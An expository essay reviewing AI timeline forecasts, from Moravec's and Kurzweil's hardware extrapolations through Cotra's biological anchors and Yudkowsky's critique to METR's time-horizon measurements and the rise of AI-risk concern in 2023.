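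The early forecasters' charts also left out spending and data, though data matters as much as model size in the Chinchilla formula. They left out better methods too, which matter even if they only lower the curve of loss against computation. With Kaplan's exponent, a method that lowers loss by 5% at every scale has the same effect as using 2.8 times as much computation. The forecasters also could not point to a general algorithm that would keep improving as computers did. Gwern made this objection in the 2000s, when the whole idea "smacked of numerology", and later admitted that "the algorithms did come".

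Moravec was right that a shortage of computation was holding AI back. Training AlexNet would have taken 16,000 years at 1 MIPS, which strongly supports his claim. But in 1998 a careful reader had little reason to be confident that the algorithms would be developed on time.

By 2020 a measured link between computation and performance was available, but most researchers still paid it little attention. Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that they greeted the GPT-3 paper with "much scoffing" at the cost of such modest gains in test scores. In Gwern's account, the public noticed the model only once OpenAI let people try it.

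## How the old forecasts turned out, and a second attempt from brain estimates

By the time GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the target dates of some of the old forecasts had already passed. Each forecast combined a prediction about hardware with one about intelligence, and the hardware predictions are much easier to check.

### What the money bought

In *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would do ten trillion operations a second before 2010. It arrived early. Moravec wrote in April 2004 that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh G5 computers for about $6 million, and that the cluster had run a benchmark at over ten trillion operations a second. Several other supercomputers could already do that. Yudkowsky puts the date at 2008, which is still before 2010.

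No machine of human ability came with it. Roboticists could not get time on the big supercomputers. Seegrid was building vehicles that steered by camera, with onboard computers that did about a billion operations a second, which Moravec rated as equal to the brain of a guppy. This refutes the idea that AI would appear as soon as any machine was fast enough, but not Moravec's own forecast, since by 1988 he had tied human-level robots to cheap computers.

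Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so checking the forecasts for cheap computers requires specifying a number format as well as a price. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, listed the V100, an Nvidia chip for AI, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000. That is its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a short format common in AI; the chip is about eight times slower on 32-bit numbers. In 2020, $1,000 therefore bought about 10¹³ operations a second in the 16-bit format.

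Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips since 2023 is that performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year, a doubling every 21 months. If that rate held for all six years, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2026. This is the price of a share of an expensive chip, without the rest of the computer. The forecasts compare as follows:

| Forecast | Estimated date, 16-bit numbers | Estimated date, 32-bit numbers |
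|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ for $1,000 by 2030 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ for $1,000 before 2030 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: 10¹⁶ for $1,000 around 2023 | 2037 | 2043 |

Computers are therefore reaching Moravec's 100 million MIPS, or about 10¹⁴ operations a second, close to his date. But from the personal computer of 1997 to the 16-bit estimate for 2026, computer power doubled about every 17 months on average, rather than every 12 as he believed. His forecast held up only because "before 2030" allowed for slower growth.

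Kurzweil's forecast had no such margin. The formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives about 10¹⁷ calculations a second for $1,000 in 2026, a thousand times the 16-bit estimate. His curve passed that estimate, 10¹⁴, in late 2016, so real price-performance is about ten years behind it. The 16-bit estimate already allows for his assumption that special circuits would do neural-network calculations cheaply, since the V100 is a chip of that kind. His forecast was too high because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, to 11 months by 2023, but it lengthened. Modis had warned that the exponential would flatten, and so far growth has slowed but not stopped.

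Hardware that matched Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was available much earlier to anyone with enough money. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is 40 times Kurzweil's estimate and 4,000 times Moravec's, but nobody had a human-level AI to run on it.

### Vinge's window, with four years left

Taken literally, Vinge's 1993 prediction of superhuman intelligence within thirty years failed in 2023. Yudkowsky suspects Vinge chose the figure as a joke at his own expense, because Charles Platt had observed that AI forecasters always put success thirty years away. Yudkowsky takes Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 as the serious forecast.

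That window is still open in December 2026, and AI is far closer to what Vinge described than it was when Yudkowsky wrote in 2021. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. These models don't yet surpass humans at everything, but 2030 no longer seems an absurd date for a machine that does. Vinge's forecast was also easier to get right because it covered 25 years rather than a single year.

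Kurzweil, Legg and Moravec (in *Mind Children*) predicted human-level machines in about 2028 or later, so their dates have not passed either. Yudkowsky quotes two of his own predictions against himself, and both of their dates have passed. In 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic estimate for an AI that improved itself far beyond human level, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015.

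### The cost of training

Carlsmith objected to Moravec's and Kurzweil's method on the grounds that, in machine learning, producing the software takes hardware too. This is a more specific version of the old complaint about missing software, and few people had made it in the 1990s. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games of Go against itself during training.

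A brain-equivalent estimate measures the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one. Moravec put the brain's equivalent at 10¹⁴ operations a second. A single computer of that speed in 2020 would have needed a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to perform the roughly 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3. Training Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list, would take it about 160,000 years. A forecast based only on when hardware can run a mind will therefore give too early a date, unless someone has a far bigger machine to train it.

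Yudkowsky argues that Moravec couldn't have foreseen this. In 1988 a chess programmer wrote a search procedure and ran it, with no long training phase in between. Researchers could train neural networks only about three layers deep, and deeper ones failed. Even in 2007, the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models. Yudkowsky explains that nobody then had a standard way to improve a single model by using much more computation. Yudkowsky himself expected machines to learn while they were thinking.

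This defence is mostly fair, though Moravec came closer than Yudkowsky allows. He was right to suggest training robot programs on supercomputers, but his factor of a thousand was far too small.

### Why AI did not wait for cheap machines

The other error pushed the forecasts in the opposite direction. Moravec tied his forecasts to the arrival of cheap computers, reasoning that supercomputers were too scarce for ordinary human work. That reasoning applies to a single artificial worker but not to training, because a company can train a model once and then sell its use to millions of customers.

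Once companies saw this, their spending on computing power grew much faster than its price fell. At the rates Epoch AI has measured, increased spending adds as much computing power in one year as cheaper chips add in three.

The forecasts left out training, which made their predicted dates too early, and spending, which made them too late. These errors partly cancelled, which is one reason to be careful about praising a date that turns out nearly right.

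### A new brain estimate in 2020

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk and is now called Coefficient Giving, wanted better estimates of when advanced AI might arrive to guide its grants. Its researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train a comparable machine.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The first is to count what the brain's parts do. In the blogger Scott Alexander's summary (*Biological Anchors*, 2022), the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on about one signal a second, and each signal is worth about one operation, which gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The second, Moravec's, scales up from a part of the brain that programs can already imitate. The third sets an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle, which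 gives the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. The fourth, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, is based on how much information the brain's parts send each other.

Carlsmith trusted the first method most and found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough with the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹. He gave less weight to Moravec's method because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and because nobody knows how much computation is needed to replicate the retina's function fully. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells implied higher figures than Moravec's.

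Carlsmith's range still includes both Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶. Two decades of neuroscience had not shown either man to be badly wrong, but had not narrowed the uncertainty below a factor of ten thousand either. Carlsmith also warned that these are estimates of how much computing power would be enough, and that the most efficient program for a task might not resemble the brain at all and might need far less.

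### Six guesses at the cost of training a mind

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) added training to the calculation. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra published the report as a work in progress that did not represent the foundation's view.

According to Alexander, Cotra started with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied by ten, assuming that engineers would do somewhat worse than evolution. A network that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with about ten operations a second for each parameter, has 10¹⁵ parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3. She then used scaling laws to estimate how much computation it would take to train.

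That cost depends on what she called the horizon, the time a learner has to wait to find out how well it did. A gambler at a slot machine finds out in a second, while the founder of a company may need ten years. Since nobody knew which horizon a human-level machine would need, Cotra used three. She added three further estimates that approach the problem differently:

| Basis of the estimate | Training compute (operations) | Weight |
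|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| One human upbringing | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| The whole of animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| A network with as many parameters as the genome | 10³³ | 10% |

(The weights in Alexander's summary add up to 90%.)

The figure for an upbringing is the brain's 10¹⁵ operations a second times a billion seconds. GPT-3 had already used nearly that much computation without becoming anything like an adult human, and Cotra gave this estimate the lowest weight. For evolution, she multiplied the 10¹⁶ seconds that animals with neurons have existed by 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and 10⁵ operations a second for each, as if every animal were a nematode worm. The highest figure in the table is 10¹⁷ times the lowest, a much wider spread than any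 in the arguments over Moravec's retina-based estimate.

Cotra then compared the cost with what somebody would pay. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and to double every two years after that, up to a limit of 1% of national income.

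On the medium estimate of 10³³ operations, for example, the training run would have cost 10¹⁶ dollars in 2020, far more money than exists. If falling computing prices and better algorithms each halve the cost every two and a half years, together they halve it every 15 months. By 2040 the cost has fallen by a factor of 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, to $150 billion. The spending line rises from $1 billion in 2025 to about $180 billion in 2040, so the two lines cross just before 2040.

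Cotra combined all six estimates, each with a wide margin of error, and those that required more computing power made the forecast later. Her median date for transformative AI was 2052. She put the chance that it would arrive by 2031 at 10%, and the chance that it would arrive by 2100 at nearly 80%.

Cotra's forecast was a hardware-extrapolation chart with the two missing parts added. It also partly answered the old complaint about software. As Carlsmith pointed out, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write, so an estimate of how much training is needed partly measures how hard the software is to create. But this worked only if Cotra knew how much ability a given amount of training would produce. She could use the scaling laws to estimate how well a network would predict text, but she still relied on the comparison with the brain to get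 from there to human ability.

Epoch AI said that the report had probably had a major influence on AI safety researchers and that people had already used its results in AI governance work. Many of those readers were already worried about AI. The new forecast helped them decide how urgent the danger was, which is a smaller achievement than persuading people that it exists.

### Yudkowsky's twenty watts

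Yudkowsky answered in 2021 with a long imaginary dialogue in which he argues in turn with Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy. His main claim is that the date of human-level AI depends on three things:

1. How much computing power is available.
2. How much people know about building minds.
3. How much computing power it takes to build one with a given amount of knowledge.

The first follows a smooth curve, but nobody knows how to graph the second, and the third is almost completely unknown. Yudkowsky agrees that the lines will cross, because the computing power required falls as knowledge grows while the power available rises. But forecasters can draw only the line for available power, so they can't say when the two will cross.

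Yudkowsky tests the comparison with brains by applying it to energy instead of computation. A brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everybody knows that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argues that they must also use computation in very different ways, and that the comparison seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either uses it.

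The analogy is a good objection to Moravec, who had no general evidence that more computation produces more ability. It is a weaker objection to Cotra. By 2020 researchers had measured how a network's error falls as training compute rises, so training compute was a sensible quantity to track, whereas no such law connects AI to a budget of 20 watts. The analogy is still a good objection to using the brain to decide how much training compute is enough.

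Yudkowsky also applied Cotra's allowance for better algorithms to the past, which turned out to be his best argument. If the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years, then anything AI did in 2021 should have been possible with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times as much computing power as it took in 2021. He found this unbelievable, because in 2006 researchers were only just learning to train networks with more than a few layers.

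He expected a new approach to replace giant neural networks before Cotra's median date, because researchers look for methods that need less computing power. He also suspected that a network with GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. And he noticed that Cotra's report, written in 2020, gave a median of about 2050, the same thirty-year gap that Platt had described.

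Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended the report. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he wrote that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how people will develop transformative AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses he had heard about but still found the method useful for setting bounds on when transformative AI will arrive. If a brain-sized network trained at enormous cost would work, the date when somebody can afford one is a rough latest date for transformative AI, and a better method would only bring that date forward.

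Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. A latest date is valid only if the compute-intensive method would work at all, and he doubted that it would. But he also believed that Cotra's dates were too late, and his imaginary opponents point out that these criticisms are hard to reconcile, since AI might take longer than she thought if the method fails. He partly conceded the point and separated the two claims. He held that the method provides very little evidence about dates, and he expected AI sooner for other reasons.

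### Algorithms improved faster than Cotra assumed

In February 2026, Alexander reviewed how the forecast had turned out in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. By then, most forecasters he took seriously expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and a median in the 2050s no longer looked plausible. He used John Crox's 2025 comparison of the Bio Anchors assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements.

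Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computation, which Alexander considers impressive, because it meant foreseeing the boom in data centres. She had ignored the fact that companies would let training runs last longer. Her serious mistake was about algorithms. She had assumed that they would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was 3.0. Together with the growth in physical computation, this made effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for how well people use it, grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference. (Crox's comparison has physical computation growing 3.6-fold a year. With Epoch AI's later estimate of fivefold growth for leading language models, Cotra's total would be further off still.)

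If the computation required in the worked example falls threefold every year and everything else stays the same, the cost of the 10³³ run meets the spending line in about 2030 instead of 2040. Making the brain-based requirement a thousand times smaller has a smaller effect, bringing the date forward by less than eight years, much as in the old date formula.

Cotra got her rate mainly from one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, of how much computation later networks needed to recognise images as well as AlexNet had in 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built yet. The study's rate of 1.7-fold a year would have been better, but still much too slow. Later research found that the rate can differ tenfold between tasks. Matching AlexNet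 was an easy goal, and researchers had already made most of the improvements available for it, while the most advanced systems had far more room to improve.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. A critic who writes as Nostalgebraist pointed to that admission, although his main complaint was that the report merely restated Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later predicted faster algorithmic progress than she had. He also objected that she had used single values instead of ranges for this and other inputs, which he said made the result look more certain than it was.

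The measured rate supports Yudkowsky's argument about the past. Threefold improvement each year for 15 years multiplies to about 14 million, so matching 2021's results with 2006's methods would have taken millions of times as much computation, not fifty times as much. Nobody measured the rate over that whole period, but the larger number fits what people could do in 2006 much better.

Yudkowsky's other expectations have done less well. Alexander reports that nothing has replaced large neural networks so far and that the scaling laws have mostly held. The biggest surprise came around 2024, with models that do more computation before they answer, but Alexander doesn't count this as the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come sooner than Cotra's median, but it seems to be coming by roughly the route she described.

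### Sound method or luck?

Alexander argues that correcting a single input would have given Cotra a remarkably good forecast. Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got a date of 2030. Alexander notes that this matches the current mood, but that is only agreement between two forecasts. If human-level AI arrives in 2045, people will say that the correction went too far.

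Cotra may also have been lucky in her choice of anchors. Alexander points out that the very high and very low estimates nearly cancel out, so using the medium-horizon network alone would hardly change the answer. He says it is "still hard to tell" whether averaging worked as Cotra intended or she was lucky.

In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a reason to suspect luck from David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of his review. Cotra had to estimate how much less efficient the AI of 2020 was than the brain. According to Schneider-Joseph, she used comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, most of which would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But learning algorithms have improved enormously since 2000, so a method that measured their efficiency should give very different answers at different dates. If Cotra's figure was about right for 2020,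 her examples don't explain why.

Kurzweil's record raises a similar doubt about the older charts. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, as he predicted, he will have been right about the year but wrong about both of his main reasons, because his price-performance curve will be more than a thousand times too high by then and the software will not have come from scanning brains. Moravec's hardware forecast held up far better, but "around 2030" was his fourth predicted date, after 1986, 2004 and 2010, though the machine he had in mind also changed. A forecaster who keeps moving the date later has several chances to be right, and people remember the forecast that came true.

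Still, the dates were not pure luck. Training a network means running it many times, so systems that take more computation to run also take more to train. If minds need anything like the brain's computing power, nobody could have trained one on the machines of 1980, and somebody probably could within a few decades of having brain-level hardware. That is a reason to expect human-level AI in the first half of this century, but not to prefer 2030 to 2015 or 2050. Even this vaguer forecast was useful in 1998, when many AI researchers expected human-level AI to take centuries.

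## Trend charts of AI ability and the credibility of AI risk, 2023 to 2026

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, avoided Cotra's comparison with the brain by plotting the ability of AI systems directly. In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the length of tasks the best AI systems could finish was doubling about every seven months.

### How METR measures a time horizon

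An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the work rather than how long the system runs, since AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three sets. The shortest 66 were single steps of software development work that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, took people one minute to about 30 hours. The remaining seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. Programs scored all the answers, so every task needed a result that a program could check.

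The researchers then timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. The timings came from over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length was the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. The researchers estimated the lengths of the other 21 tasks themselves.

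They tested 13 AI models released between 2019 and 2025, usually with eight attempts at each task. Longer tasks were harder for the models too. The logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate. For each model the researchers fitted a curve, which can be written as

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)**

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half for any *β*. The formula has the same form as the Elo formula in chess, with the task in place of the opponent.

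The 50% threshold is also the easiest to measure. One of the chart's main authors estimated in a note published by METR (2026) that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a *β* of about 1, which gives these chances for some of the tasks in the paper:

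| Task | Human time | Chance of success on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 98% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 87% |
| Write a program to convert data between two formats | 56 minutes | 51% |
| Make a program for testing share trades 30 times faster | 8 hours | 11% |

Finally, the researchers plotted the horizons against the models' release dates and fitted a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* observes that AI forecasting has often lacked a good measure of performance for the vertical axis, and takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real.

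### From seven months to less than four

Kwa and colleagues used their trend much as Moravec had used his, to predict when it would reach a chosen level, in their case a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The model o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of that. At 218 days per doubling, an estimate based on past growth, the wait would be 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be only 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, the wait would double. The date therefore depends much more on the rate of growth than on the starting point, as it did in the old date formula.

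"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" gave a main forecast that AI would reach a one-month time horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. The paper added that AI would more likely than not reach it by early 2028 if the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025 continued.

The growth of AI time horizons did speed up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's 27-hour horizons, it had fallen to about 3.6 months. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year, compared with 3.3 for doubling every 212 days. At the faster rate, a 27-hour horizon would reach 167 hours in about September 2027.

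The measurements became less certain as the models improved, because METR had too few long tasks. The first set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, including 31 of at least eight hours, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November report therefore used new, longer tasks. Changing the tasks can change the measured horizons even if the models stay the same, so the two doubling times are not perfectly comparable.

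METR also tested models on some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale using item-response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is from which questions each test-taker got right. A model that passes tests most others fail gets a high score even if it never took some of the other tests. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. The top score had been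 rising about 14 points a year, so five points is roughly four months' progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the index can cover many kinds of test because it does not convert scores into a familiar unit such as human time. But this also means nobody can tell what a model with a score of 174 can do without looking at the tests.

### Are the human times right?

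In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin attacked the timings of the human workers. The set of 97 tasks had only about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people recruited through METR employees' professional contacts. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest, so most of them earned more by working slowly. They also lacked background knowledge. On a few jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If a task that takes a contractor five hours takes an expert one hour, a five-hour horizon overstates the AI's ability.

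METR did not comment on Witkin's article before publication, but it accepts much of its criticism. METR's guide to the chart says the human times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project, and recommends thinking of a new employee or a freelance contractor instead. METR's main defence is that such errors affect every model alike, so they shift the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

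Witkin replied that the errors may grow with the length of the task, since a specialist can save hours on a long job but hardly any time on a ten-second one. The true slope would then be shallower. If METR timed the shortest tasks correctly but overestimated the length of hour-long tasks tenfold, the error would account for 3.3 of the about ten doublings between the models of 2019 and those of early 2025. The remaining seven would still give a doubling every ten months, so the long trend would still hold.

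The recent acceleration is more vulnerable to measurement error. Growth from one hour to 27 hours is only 4.8 doublings, and a new tenfold error over that range would remove most of them. In January 2026, METR's author acknowledged that most of the longer tasks had no timed attempts, so a consistent error in estimating their length could distort the acceleration measured in 2025.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, since an error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, the opposite of what Witkin would expect. ErnestScribbler could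 not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned whether equal steps on the chart represent equal progress. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty rises with the time it takes a human. On METR's tasks, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so its successors could reach 30 minutes relatively easily. Their method predicts success better than METR's, especially for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They do not dispute the exponential growth.

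Another complaint is that AI companies can train for the test. Witkin estimated that about a third of the task families in the largest set had solutions online that models could have learned. *How to game the METR plot* points out that companies were already training models on machine learning and cybersecurity. It adds that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered in 2025, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. METR's author agreed that companies can train on any kind of task that a program can grade, and that it is hard to build such tasks without overestimating how well models do real work.

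### Does the trend hold for real work?

Critics of Moravec's and Kurzweil's charts had said that faster computers might not be more capable. A similar worry about METR's chart is that models good at short, well-defined software tasks may be much worse at jobs.

Kwa and colleagues tested this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point lowered success by about 8%. But models improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, which is METR's best evidence that the trend applies beyond its tests.

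The level of ability varies between kinds of work. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to fields such as self-driving and using a computer by looking at its screen. The trends were similarly exponential, but time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Epoch AI reported that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics. Companies can train models intensively in those fields because a computer can check the answers, so Epoch AI warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

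Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the charts with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's work. Naam estimated 80% horizons for the companies' models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out at 12 minutes. One heading, "Is the Singularity Near?", echoes the title of Kurzweil's 2005 book, but the objection is about real work and resembles what Lanier told Kurzweil in 2000.

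Part of this gap comes from Naam's conversion, since METR had not measured a 26.7-hour horizon at 80% success. METR had also warned that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand over every task of that length. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap grew between June and October 2026, because horizons on OpenAI's internal work rose much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, METR's result that messy and clean tasks improve at similar rates will not hold for research work, but four months of data from one company cannot settle the question.

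Epoch AI also found a gap between models' scores on its index and their performance on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Even a perfect measure of AI ability would not measure danger. Nguyen and Fithian mention that *The New York Times* compared METR's chart to Moore's law, and that Jacob Steinhardt, writing about AI safety, compared it to the Keeling curve of atmospheric carbon dioxide and suggested it could play the same role for AI risk. But nobody can calculate the harm to expect from a model with a one-month time horizon the way scientists can calculate the warming to expect from a rise in carbon dioxide. Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because it "intuitively seems"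 that such a system could be capable of causing a catastrophe.

### What happened in 2023

There are three common accounts of how AI risk became a mainstream concern. One credits measured trends in computation and ability. Another credits ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, because it let ordinary people see what AI could do. The third credits warnings by leading researchers. The order of events helps to separate them:

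| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | OpenAI publishes its chart of training compute |
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues publish scaling laws |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and an open letter asks for a six-month pause in training stronger systems |
| May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives sign a statement on the risk of extinction |
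| October and November 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI, and Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit |
| March 2025 | METR publishes its time-horizon chart |

The time-horizon chart appeared 22 months after the extinction statement, so it cannot have caused the change in 2023. The training-compute chart and the scaling laws came early enough, but for years only specialists paid much attention to them. By contrast, the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement within six months of ChatGPT's release, and governments held a summit within a year.

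The charts probably had a large indirect effect. Scaling laws gave OpenAI a reason to expect that a much larger model would be worth its cost, and GPT-3 and its successors led to ChatGPT. Measured trends therefore probably convinced the developers, whose systems then convinced many other people. Moravec's charts could not have had this effect, because a company could not use them to estimate what its spending would buy.

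In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. Only 18% had used ChatGPT by then, so news coverage must have played a part. The question was about AI in general, so people worried about their jobs or privacy would have given the same answer as people worried about extinction.

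### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind AlexNet, left Google in May 2023 so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

He explained to *MIT Technology Review* that large language models had up to about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, but GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that the models' way of learning might be better than the brain's. Many copies of a model can also learn different things at once and share them all, which people cannot do.

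Unlike Moravec, Hinton compared the brain with a machine that already worked, and he was alarmed because a much smaller network already contained so much knowledge.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause. He wrote that year that he had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led him to think it might take only five to 20 years. His warning and Hinton's both followed from what the systems could do, so the explanation that credits expert warnings is hard to separate from the one that credits ChatGPT, although both men understood the models far better than most users did.

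In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety organised a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no argument or data, so anyone it persuaded was relying on the signatories, who included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Kurzweil and Moravec had earlier published pages of data, with few endorsements from people of similar standing.

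Chatbots persuaded some people, but Aaronson dates his own change of mind to the pandemic. He accepted the forecast of rapid progress but not the most alarming view of its consequences. He put the chance of the classic disaster, in which a superintelligent machine pursuing some arbitrary goal destroys humanity, at about 2%, a figure he got, half in jest, by averaging his friends' opinions.

### What surveys and experiments found

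In surveys of AI researchers, too, the predicted arrival of advanced AI moved earlier while the median estimate of its danger stayed the same. Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would outperform people at every task, and how likely the long-run result was to be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median date for a 50% chance of such machines moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey, which closed before ChatGPT appeared, to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both surveys, as it had been in 2016.

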